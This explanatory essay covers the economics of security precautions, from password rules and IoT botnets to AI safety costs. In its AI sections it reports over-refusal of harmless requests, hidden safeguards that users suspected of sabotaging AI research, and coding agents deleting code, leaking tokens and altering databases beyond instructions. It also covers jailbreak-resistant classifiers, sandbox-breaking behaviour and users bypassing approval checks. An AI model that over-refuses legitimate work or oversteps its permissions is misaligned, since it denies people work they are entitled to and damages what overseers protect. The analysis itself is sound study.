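Uncertainty about disasters can also justify caution. The example assumes that a breach costs $20 million, but the manager can't know this. The rule would pay for itself if the average breach cost $367 million, which is possible if most breaches would do modest damage but a few would destroy the company. She doesn't know how much the rule would reduce the risk either. By erring on the side of safety, she may be serving her employer as well as herself. But she could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so she needs some reason to think that this particular rule would prevent it.

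Security teams also hesitate to remove rules because attackers adapt. Few criminals steal passwords by looking over someone's shoulder, since guessing them or using malicious software is easier. If those methods stopped working, more criminals might try looking over shoulders, and a precaution that seems unnecessary today could become useful.

Security teams can adapt without making every rule stricter each year. Florêncio and Herley point out that faster computers help attackers only with offline guessing, and a site can cancel out that gain. If computers become ten times as fast, the site can make its password scrambling take ten times as much computation, and users don't have to change anything.

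### Who takes the blame for dropping a rule

If the firm already has the two-minute rule, removing it saves a net $1.73 million a year. The manager gets none of this money, but she may lose her job if a breach follows. The yearly chance of a breach is 1.5% with the rule and 2% without it, so three out of four breaches after the removal would have happened anyway, but she can't show that hers was one of them.

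Even proposing to drop a precaution can provoke fierce argument. In June 2009, the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with a suggestion that websites should stop hiding passwords behind dots as people type them. After a week of argument on blogs, he wrote that he had "probably" been wrong, according to slides by Herley (2016), *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. Herley uses the episode to ask why such a simple question is so hard to settle.

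A manager takes less risk by dropping a rule after an official body has dropped it, as the British and US governments both did with regular password changes. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring et al., 2023) reports that by 2023 researchers had been discussing the end of this rule for at least 13 years. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, dropped it in February 2020. d.vinci, a German software company that made its users choose a new password every 90 days, told them that it would stop doing so in May 2021. It said that it had the rule because of the BSI's advice and was removing it because that advice had changed. If an attacker had then used an old password, d.vinci could have pointed to the government's advice.

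This protection comes with a delay. The company removed its rule 15 months after the BSI changed its advice. In that time, a rule as expensive as the one in the example would cost a firm $2.3 million.

Official bodies can't stop others from repeating advice they have withdrawn. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025) notes that media outlets and social networks still urge people to change their passwords every 1 February, years after the BSI stopped recommending it. Websites have also been slow to change. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022) found that very few of the popular sites it tested did what research recommends.

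A firm can make it easier to drop a rule by sharing the decision. In CASA's *The dilemma of IT security officers*, the researchers who ran the workshops with security chiefs suggest giving them a place on risk committees alongside other parts of the business. A head of sales on such a committee would have a reason to object to a rule that took two minutes a day of the sales staff's time. If the committee dropped the rule and a breach followed, the security manager would share the blame with colleagues.

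## When does neglect that suits each person leave everyone less secure?

A user who skips a precaution saves himself effort, but other people may lose more than he saves. This happens most easily when criminals use his device to attack others without harming him. It happens less often than people usually assume, because many weaknesses are not worth an attacker's time. When it does happen, the product's maker can often remove the danger with far less effort than its users could.

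### An update that nobody installs

Suppose installing an update takes a user $10 worth of effort. It saves him $4 in expected losses and saves other people $15, because criminals would otherwise use his computer to attack them. Installing it would leave him $6 worse off, so he skips it, even though it would leave everyone together $9 better off. If a million users make the same choice, they and their victims are $9 million worse off in total.

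The rule for rational rejection compares the cost of advice, C, with Δp × H, where H is the harm to the user herself. If each attack also does harm E to other people, Herley's argument still explains why she neglects the advice, but no longer justifies it, when

Δp × H < C < Δp × (H + E).

In the example, the $10 lies between $4 and $19.

Some security advice isn't worth following even when harm to others is counted. Reading web addresses for a minute a day takes time worth $88 a year, while on Herley's figures a user loses an average of 87 cents a year to phishing. Even if the habit stopped every phishing attack, it would be worthwhile only if each attack that would otherwise have succeeded did about $23,600 of harm to other people. An attack on an employee who handles her firm's payments could do that much damage, but one on a typical home user probably couldn't.

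LoJack is a hidden car tracker. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each tracker makes stealing any car riskier. According to a study by Ayres and Levitt, cited in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002), owners who install LoJack get less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, one more tracker can be worth up to 15 times what it costs. A visible burglar alarm may instead send the thief to a neighbour's house.

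### How people's efforts combine

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways a system can depend on several people's work, using city walls as an example. In the total-effort case, the builders share one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work. In the weakest-link case, the enemy climbs over the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

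Suppose two firms share a computer system. A breach would cost firm A $1,000 and firm B $700, and an hour of security work costs either firm $100. The chance of a breach is 50% if neither firm does any security work, and each hour that counts toward the system's security halves that chance.

| Case | Hours that count | What the firms do | Chance of a breach | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
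| Total effort | Both firms' hours added up | A works two hours, B none | 12.5% | Three hours in all |
| Weakest link | The smaller number | Each works one hour | 25% | Two hours each |
| Best shot | The larger number | A works two hours, B none | 12.5% | Three hours by one firm |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, firm A's first hour of work saves it $250 and its second saves it $125. A third would save it only $62.50, less than the hour costs, so A stops at two. Firm B has less to lose and free rides on A's work. The third hour would save the two firms $106.25 together, more than it costs, but neither would save enough on its own to justify doing it.

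In the weakest-link case, neither firm can free-ride on the other. B stops after an hour because a second would save it only $87.50, and A would gain nothing by continuing alone. The firm with less to lose therefore sets the level of security for both. One more hour from each firm would cost $200 in total and save them $212.50 between them.

Varian expects the best-shot case to end the same way as the total-effort case. With these figures, it could also end with B working one hour and A not working, because A would have to work two hours to improve on B's one hour.

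Varian shows that when some people find the work harder than others, a larger group makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. For example, if 1% of people would give away their password, and any password opens the whole network, a firm with 100 employees has a 63% chance of employing at least one such person.

The best remedy also differs. For total effort, Varian would fine the party that can do the work most cheaply and set the fine equal to the others' losses. If A had to pay another $700 after a breach, it would work the third hour. In the weakest-link case, a fine is generally not enough, so he would have a court set a standard of care and make anyone who falls short pay for the other party's loss. If the standard were two hours and A met it, B would save $337.50 by working its second hour.

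### Waiting for the others

In the weakest-link case, both firms may also do no work if each expects the other to do none. Kunreuther and Heal analyse a similar trap, using airlines as their main example. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen its bags.

In their numerical example, a company without protection has a 20% chance of causing itself a loss of $1,000. An unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of the same loss. Protection costs $185 and removes only the company's own 20% risk. The expected costs are:

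| | B protects itself | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | A $185, B $185 | A $285, B $200 |
| **A doesn't** | A $200, B $285 | A $280, B $280 |

Company A saves $15 by protecting itself if B does too, but saves $5 by going without protection if B does not protect itself. It is therefore stable for both companies to protect themselves, and also for both to go without. If both go without, each is $95 worse off than if both had protected themselves, but neither can do better by changing its choice alone.

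A fine of just over $5 would be enough to make protection the better choice for each company, whatever it expected the other to do. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require its members to protect themselves, or that one insurer covering both companies could require protection and lower their premiums in return.

Computer networks make the problem worse. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a virus can copy itself to every machine. If k other computers on the network are unprotected, protecting one more is worth, to its owner,

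$200 × 0.9ᵏ.

Protection is worth $200 to an owner when everyone else has it, $77 when nine others lack it, and $1.15 when 49 do. With 49 others unprotected, an owner whose time is valued at Herley's wage would be right to refuse protection that took five minutes, though he would have spent hours on it if everyone else were protected.

The same formula can produce tipping, in which enough people protect themselves that the rest follow. Suppose protection costs $150 and none of ten computers has it. Nobody buys it, because it is worth only $77 to each owner. If someone pays to protect seven of the computers, each of the other three owners has only two unprotected neighbours, and protection is worth $162 to them. All three then buy it, and all ten owners have a reason to keep it. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) work out in *You Only Die Once* when tipping occurs among people whose costs and risks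 differ.

### Why most weak users escape

A weakest-link model assumes that somebody will find and exploit the weak point. Most internet users have several weak points, yet most users come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain that an attacker targets many users at once, so his average income from them has to exceed his average costs.

Their best example is the person who uses her dog's name as her bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, a program can find the dog's name online for 1%, and it can find the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into

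1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

account for every million people he investigates. If the account holds $100 and 100 criminals have had the same idea, his average share is $1. He would have to research a million dogs for that, so he does something else, and the dog owner keeps her money.

An attacker could do better if he knew whom to pick. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates that if one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he needs a clue that is 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among everyone else. He also can't study each person closely, because even if there were two million criminals, each would have a thousand of the world's two billion users to deal with.

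These arguments make the weakest-link picture a poor guide to the danger an ordinary user faces. Her neglect can still harm others, though, because she often escapes attack only thanks to other people's care. Florêncio and Herley describe a user who keeps "abcdefg" as her password while everyone else chooses a strong one. Guessing passwords is then no longer profitable, so nobody guesses hers, and she free-rides on the others' effort.

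Free riding is fairly safe while few people share the same bad habit, but it can suddenly become dangerous when more people pick it up. Suppose it costs $5,000 to try a certain attack on a million people, and each victim yields $100. With 40 vulnerable people, the attack would bring in only $4,000, so nobody tries it. If 20 more people become careless in the same way, it brings in $6,000, and the first 40 lose their money along with the newcomers. Florêncio and Herley conclude that variety protects a population better than strength does.

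An attack can become worthwhile when it gets easier to carry out, just as it can when there are more potential victims. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley thought that reused passwords were hard to exploit, because a criminal with someone's Facebook password still had to find her bank username. They supposed that 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords would give a criminal a one-in-ten chance of getting into one bank account. Credential stuffing has since made it easier to try stolen passwords on other sites. Users who had reused passwords safely for years became worth attacking, even though their habits hadn't changed.

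Florêncio and Herley also limit their argument to attackers who want the victim's money. They leave out spies, people with a grudge, and criminals who use someone's computer without harming its owner. In the last case, the owner cannot judge from her own losses how much harm her neglect does.

### When somebody else is the victim

Poorly secured devices can do widespread harm to people who don't own them. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 common factory-set logins. At its peak, the network of hijacked devices, or botnet, included some 600,000 of them. That October, attackers used such devices to flood Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites. For several hours, many people couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites.

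A hijacked camera usually kept working, so its owner lost almost nothing and had no reason to change the password. If it took ten minutes per device, securing all 600,000 would have cost $1.45 million at the wage Herley used. The attacks almost certainly did more harm than that, so other people were worse off because of neglect that was rational for each owner. Warning the owners would not have helped much, because few could have noticed the problem and some manufacturers had built in passwords that owners couldn't change.

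Updates are a more mixed case, because people who skip them often suffer too. Microsoft published a fix for a serious fault in Windows on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, hit more than 200,000 computers without the fix in over 150 countries (August, Dao and Kim, 2018, *Market Segmentation and Software Security*). A month after that, NotPetya spread through the same fault and cost the shipping company Maersk alone between $200 million and $300 million. The organisations affected had good reasons of their own to update, but each unprotected machine also gave the malware another place to spread from.

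In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which passes insurance claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. They got in through a remote-access system that accepted a password without a second proof of identity, although company policy required one. The parent company, UnitedHealth, disconnected the affected systems, and many medical practices couldn't bill insurers normally for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people.

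The attack also cost UnitedHealth more than $2 billion, so leaving out 2FA was a bad decision for the company itself. The practices were like Varian's careful firm with a careless partner. They depended on a login they didn't control, however well they protected their own computers.

### Paying for updates or requiring them

Someone who wants the user in the first example to install his update could pay him. Any payment above $6 would leave him better off for installing it. The payment only moves money from one person to another, so society still gains $9.

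August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, compare this approach with three others in a mathematical model. The alternatives are to leave the decision to users, to make updating compulsory, or to tax use of the software. The best policy depends on the risk, the effort of updating and whether the software is free:

| Type of software | Situation | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
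| Sold by a company | High risk and costly updates | Pay users to update |
| Sold by a company | Low risk or cheap updates | Leave it to users |
| Free | Low risk and cheap updates | Pay users to update |
| Free | Any other situation | Tax use of the software |

Compulsory updating is never the best of the policies compared. Tunca (2004), presenting an earlier version of the work, went further and called it unhelpful. The likely reason is that once most people have updated, an attack has few computers left to spread through, so the last few updates prevent little harm but still take the remaining users the full effort. A tax instead discourages people from using free software if they get little from it and would probably never update it.

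August and colleagues propose charging for the right to refuse updates. A customer could pay full price and decide for himself whether to update, or get a discount and let the vendor update his computer automatically. If keeping that right cost our user more than $6, he would accept automatic updates, as he would for a rebate. In their model, this usually makes the software safer and more profitable. It can also leave society worse off, because the vendor may set prices that lead some people not to use the software.

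These rankings assume that users respond correctly to prices and risks. At the simulated bank, where the screen showed the odds and the money involved, only about half of people's choices were right. A rebate could also be expensive, since the vendor would have to pay people who would have updated anyway.

### Protection that users don't have to work for

Making the update easier to install can be more effective than paying the user to install it. If automatic installation cuts his cost from $10 to $2, he gains $2 overall and other people still gain $15. Installing it is then in his interest as well as theirs, so he needs neither a payment nor a sense of duty.

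That $2 has to include the risk of a faulty update. August and colleagues mention QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million because an update didn't work with its system for moving money. Large organisations with unusual software may be right to test updates first. Most home users can't test them, and gain little from being able to wait.

Providers can also turn on 2FA for their users. Google did this for more than 150 million people in late 2021 and reported that break-ins to their accounts then fell by half, though it did not publish a controlled comparison. The change reached far more people than a request would have, since few users turn on 2FA themselves. Opening the passkey setup by default also worked on the medical booking website.

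A manufacturer can give each camera its own password at very little cost per device, while each owner would need ten minutes to set one. By Varian's reasoning, the manufacturer should bear the cost of failure. But it has little reason to act if its customers don't notice the difference and the victims of an attack can't make it pay.

Some governments now require safer products. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of connected consumer devices with a shared factory password and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. The password ban blocks the method Mirai used to infect devices, but only on new ones. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring products to have secure default settings and, where appropriate, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. As adopted, the Act requires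 manufacturers to report, from September 2026, vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and its main requirements apply from December 2027. Companies that break the central rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which gives them a reason to consider harm that their customers would never notice.

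## What do safety measures in AI systems cost the people who use them?

AI developers build most safety measures into the product, just as a camera maker can give every camera its own password. Users may still notice these measures when a model refuses a harmless request, gives a worse answer or costs more to use. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these effects are small for most people. They are much larger for biologists and security specialists, because the strictest filters cover their fields.

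### Three kinds of alignment tax

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the idea of the alignment tax, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* traces it to a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky on the extra development time that safety takes and a 2020 talk by Christiano. Christiano thought the tax could be dealt with in two ways, by developers being willing to accept it or by researchers reducing it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the extremes. If making a system safe had no drawbacks, nobody would have a reason to release an unsafe one. If it removed all of the system's usefulness, developers could only choose between an unsafe system and none.

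Jan Leike divides the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions:

| Tax | What it consists of | Leike's example | When users notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Worse results than without the safety work | Lower scores on some translation and question-answering tests | When answers get worse or the model refuses |
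| Development | Researchers' time, computing and human feedback | Roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost | Only if it raises the price |
| Time to deployment | Delay before release | Nine months at first, later three | Only if they are waiting for the model |

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing a model needs to do as well as it did before the safety measure was added. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He puts the tax at 40% if the model needs four answers for a tenth of its tasks, but this includes the answer it would have written anyway. Only three of the four answers are extra, so the extra computing is 3 × 10% = 30%.

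Only the costs that users notice can prompt them to look for another model. Users have less reason to accept these costs than those of a password rule, which protects their own accounts. A filter that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects the public, and the user gains no more from it than anyone else. The expected harm it prevents to her, Δp × H in the rule for rational rejection, is close to zero, so almost any cost she notices is a reason to prefer a model without the filter. Some measures do protect the user, such as an AI agent asking for approval before it deletes her files.

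### Reasoning lost in safety training

Safety training can make a model much worse at unrelated tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. One set used a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other used long reasoning. They then measured its accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that it answered harmfully:

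| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's accuracy, a drop any user would notice, and left it less accurate than before it learned to reason. The long reasoning lowered accuracy by seven points, and the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

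The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the model. After training on the examples with long reasoning, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point on the science test, or two questions out of 198, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO32B, lost eight points without becoming any safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related model had written the training examples.

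Huang and colleagues' method probably exaggerates how much reasoning ability commercial developers' models lose, because the safety training included nothing to preserve it. OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's losses by mixing in some of the original training material. Huang and colleagues also define harm broadly. One of their examples of a harmful question asks for the Spanish equivalent of "the f word", so safety training may have removed some answers that users wanted.

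*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, defines the tax on reasoning as

max(0, performance before safety training − performance after it).

For s1.1-32B, the tax was 30.9 points with the short refusals and 7.1 with the long reasoning. Other methods avoid changing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods it reviewed reduced the tax but did not quite remove it.

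Some safety training has left the product as useful as before or improved it. The study that introduced the long-reasoning examples found that they raised accuracy on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this result. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model 135 times its size, because GPT-3 was hard to get useful work out of. He adds that the comparison left out content restrictions, which could have made InstructGPT less attractive.

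### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is an AI model's refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of such requests. An early collection, XSTest (2024), had 250 requests written by hand, and OR-Bench (2025) had 80,000.

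Refusal rates on these tests can be high. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. But the requests were chosen to sound harmful. If one in 100 of a user's requests sounds harmful, a model that refuses half of those and no others refuses one request in 200.

Developers publish much lower rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Newer models sometimes refuse more often. In Anthropic's tests of computer security tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

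A model that refuses nothing would have the lowest possible refusal rate, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is good. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts, therefore adds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

Users may not benefit from explaining why they are asking. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models became more likely to refuse when told they were working in a legal setting. It also cites a computer security study in which the model refused more often when told that the user had permission.

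### What one wrong refusal in 200 costs

Suppose a safety measure wrongly refuses one request in 200, and a user makes 40 requests a day. She gets a wrong refusal every five days on average, and has an 82% chance (0.995⁴⁰) of getting through a given day without one. Over 230 working days, she makes 9,200 requests and meets 46 wrong refusals. If she needs two minutes to reword each request or find the answer elsewhere, she loses

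46 × 2 = 92 minutes a year,

or 24 seconds a day. If moving to another model took her three hours, she would need almost two years to recover that time. She would probably stay.

Refusals are rarely spread so evenly, though. If one user in 50 got all of them, each of those users would have a quarter of her requests refused, or ten a day. She would lose 77 hours a year, and would recover the time spent moving to another system in nine working days. The average refusal rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether a measure drives anyone away.

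### Cheaper filters

Many developers also use safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, especially when the user wants help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). That increase is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily be 50% lower or higher.

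A 23.7% increase in computing could matter to customers if the developer passed on the cost. Leike thought that a company even 10% more expensive than its competitors might lose many customers in the long run.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. A very cheap check reads the model's internal calculations as it writes and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive classifier. They ran the new system on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The table compares it with their own version of the older design. A serious weakness is a jailbreak that got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions:

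| | Older design | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost (older design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
| Share of traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious weaknesses per million attempts to break it | 18.7 | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the like-for-like fall in the table is about a third. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but Cunningham and colleagues counted all refusals, some of which were presumably correct. At that rate, the user who makes 40 requests a day would get at most five wrong refusals a year.

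The new system was cheaper, refused fewer requests and resisted attacks better, so a safer filter does not have to be more expensive or refuse more often. However, Cunningham and colleagues all worked for Anthropic, whose system they were judging. The people who tried to break it found only one serious weakness, so the rate of such weaknesses is uncertain.

### Broad filters on more capable models

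Safety measures again became more disruptive for some users when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was good enough at biology and computer security to be dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that requests on some topics would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session has 20 requests and each is equally likely to be rerouted, 5% of sessions corresponds to about one request in 390, which is five times the rate of the new classifiers.

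Specialists saw far more blocks than this average suggests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and computer security questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to the older model, most of them science questions. A weaker answer usually harms a user less than a refusal, but a biologist who gets one has still paid for the better model.

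Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Leike's terms, it accepted a performance tax on biologists to avoid a time-to-deployment tax on everyone. In August, a more precise filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The new filter let most ordinary health questions through but still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

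Version 5.2 followed in November, with about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer blocks for computer security and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the filters are as hard to defeat as before.

### Safeguards that users cannot see

A developer can avoid annoying users by hiding a safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard for requests about building advanced language models. In a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false positives. After criticism, Anthropic called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would now see whenever a request went to an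 older model.

Hiding a safeguard makes it hard for users to tell a restriction from an ordinary mistake, so a safeguard that affects very few requests can make them doubt many more answers. Some users accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"). Anthropic denied this and blamed mistakes and excessive caution, but confirmed that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research. One software founder pointed out that the model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if it made the right decision, so asking it doesn't settle the matter.

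### Lighter safeguards for vetted users

Under tiered access, a developer offers the same model with lighter safeguards to users it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, sold at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has the lighter safeguards. The arrangement is meant to spare specialists who pose little risk from the strict filter, while keeping it for people whose intentions the company can't check.

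Suppose it takes five hours to apply for lighter safeguards. A specialist who loses 20 minutes a day to refusals would recover those five hours in 15 working days if the application succeeds. An ordinary user who loses 24 seconds a day would need more than three years, so she has little reason to apply. The people who most need lighter safeguards therefore have the strongest reason to apply for them.

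Criminals also have a strong reason to apply for tiered access, so the vetting has to keep them out, and approved organisations have to protect their accounts from thieves. It also does little to help people with a good reason to ask but no organisation behind them, such as a student or an independent security researcher.

### Do refusals make people change models?

The evidence on this is thin and mostly anecdotal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes Matt Brown, a security consultant, who said overcautious safeguards gave him a reason to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and alter), to find hidden commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. An OpenAI engineer said the company's restrictions on such work were largely accidental and that it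 was fixing them. Many users could not adopt Brown's solution, because running a model at home takes suitable hardware and some skill.

After an update to Google's Gemini app in August 2026, its average rating on the Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Users complained that the app refused requests for harmless creative writing and a question about converting a document. The figures come from *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), published by The AI Downside, a blog that campaigns against AI. A bad review also doesn't show that its writer stopped using the app.

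A developer could measure the effect by giving a stricter filter to a random group of users and counting how many were still active three months later. That count would miss people who keep using their usual model and paste only the refused requests into another one. Pasting a request takes a few seconds for someone who already has both models open, far less than the three hours in the example.

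## Do people read the approval requests of AI agents?

Developers approve almost every request they get from an AI coding agent, often after no more than a glance. In a large experiment by Anthropic, professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, while an automated check let through 11% of the same commands. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little reason to be careful.

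### Why agents ask so often

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files, and runs commands on a developer's computer. It can do damage during an ordinary task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions agents that deleted code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. An approval request, in which the agent asks its user to allow an action, gives the user a chance to prevent such damage.

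Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally requested approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A large task involves many of both, so developers couldn't leave one unattended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

Hardly any of these requests concern something dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits where Codex didn't need approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but an automated reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven.

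A developer who spent ten seconds reading each of the 720 requests would need two hours to look for those seven. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm they could do. Suppose one request in 5,000 would lead to a mistake that takes ten hours to repair. Reading a request then saves, on average, at most

36,000 seconds ÷ 5,000 = 7.2 seconds,

which is less than the ten seconds it takes. As with certificate warnings in browsers, someone who stops reading may have judged the odds correctly. But if one deletion request in 100 would do that much harm, reading a deletion request saves up to six minutes. It then makes sense to read those and skim the rest.

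The calculation leaves out the developer's colleagues and customers, who would bear most of the loss if the agent wiped a shared database.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to them. It points out that users did reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval.

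An approval rate can't show whether people read the requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer assesses every request and still approves 99% of them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous request and no others approves 99.9%. Plans are a poor comparison, because a developer may reject a safe plan if she prefers a different solution. The 39% figure for plans is some evidence that people read them, but not that people should reject more requests.

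Better evidence comes from how many people avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval requests switched off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behaviour at OpenAI, where some users gave the agent full access and others wrote standing permissions that covered far more than they needed. These users were working around a security measure to get on with their work, as employees do when they copy files to an unencrypted drive.

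Switching off approval requests can be reasonable, for example when a developer runs the agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. But it also contributes to problems in practice. Of the 290 reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

### One dangerous command

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because the command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check:

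| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, only six more commands than the check alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

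The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the later figure may also come from a less careful group, since people who click through requests quickly may reach 50 of them more often. Fatigue during the session can't explain why testers refused so few dangerous commands early on.

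A likelier reason is that the participants had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and they had been hired to do a coding task. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. A developer working on her own company's live database might read the requests more carefully.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, but the check seems to raise few. In an earlier test by Anthropic on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

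Anthropic also has some evidence from ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model rate the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had something at risk, but they had chosen between manual approval and the automated check themselves, and those who chose the check may have given the agent different tasks.

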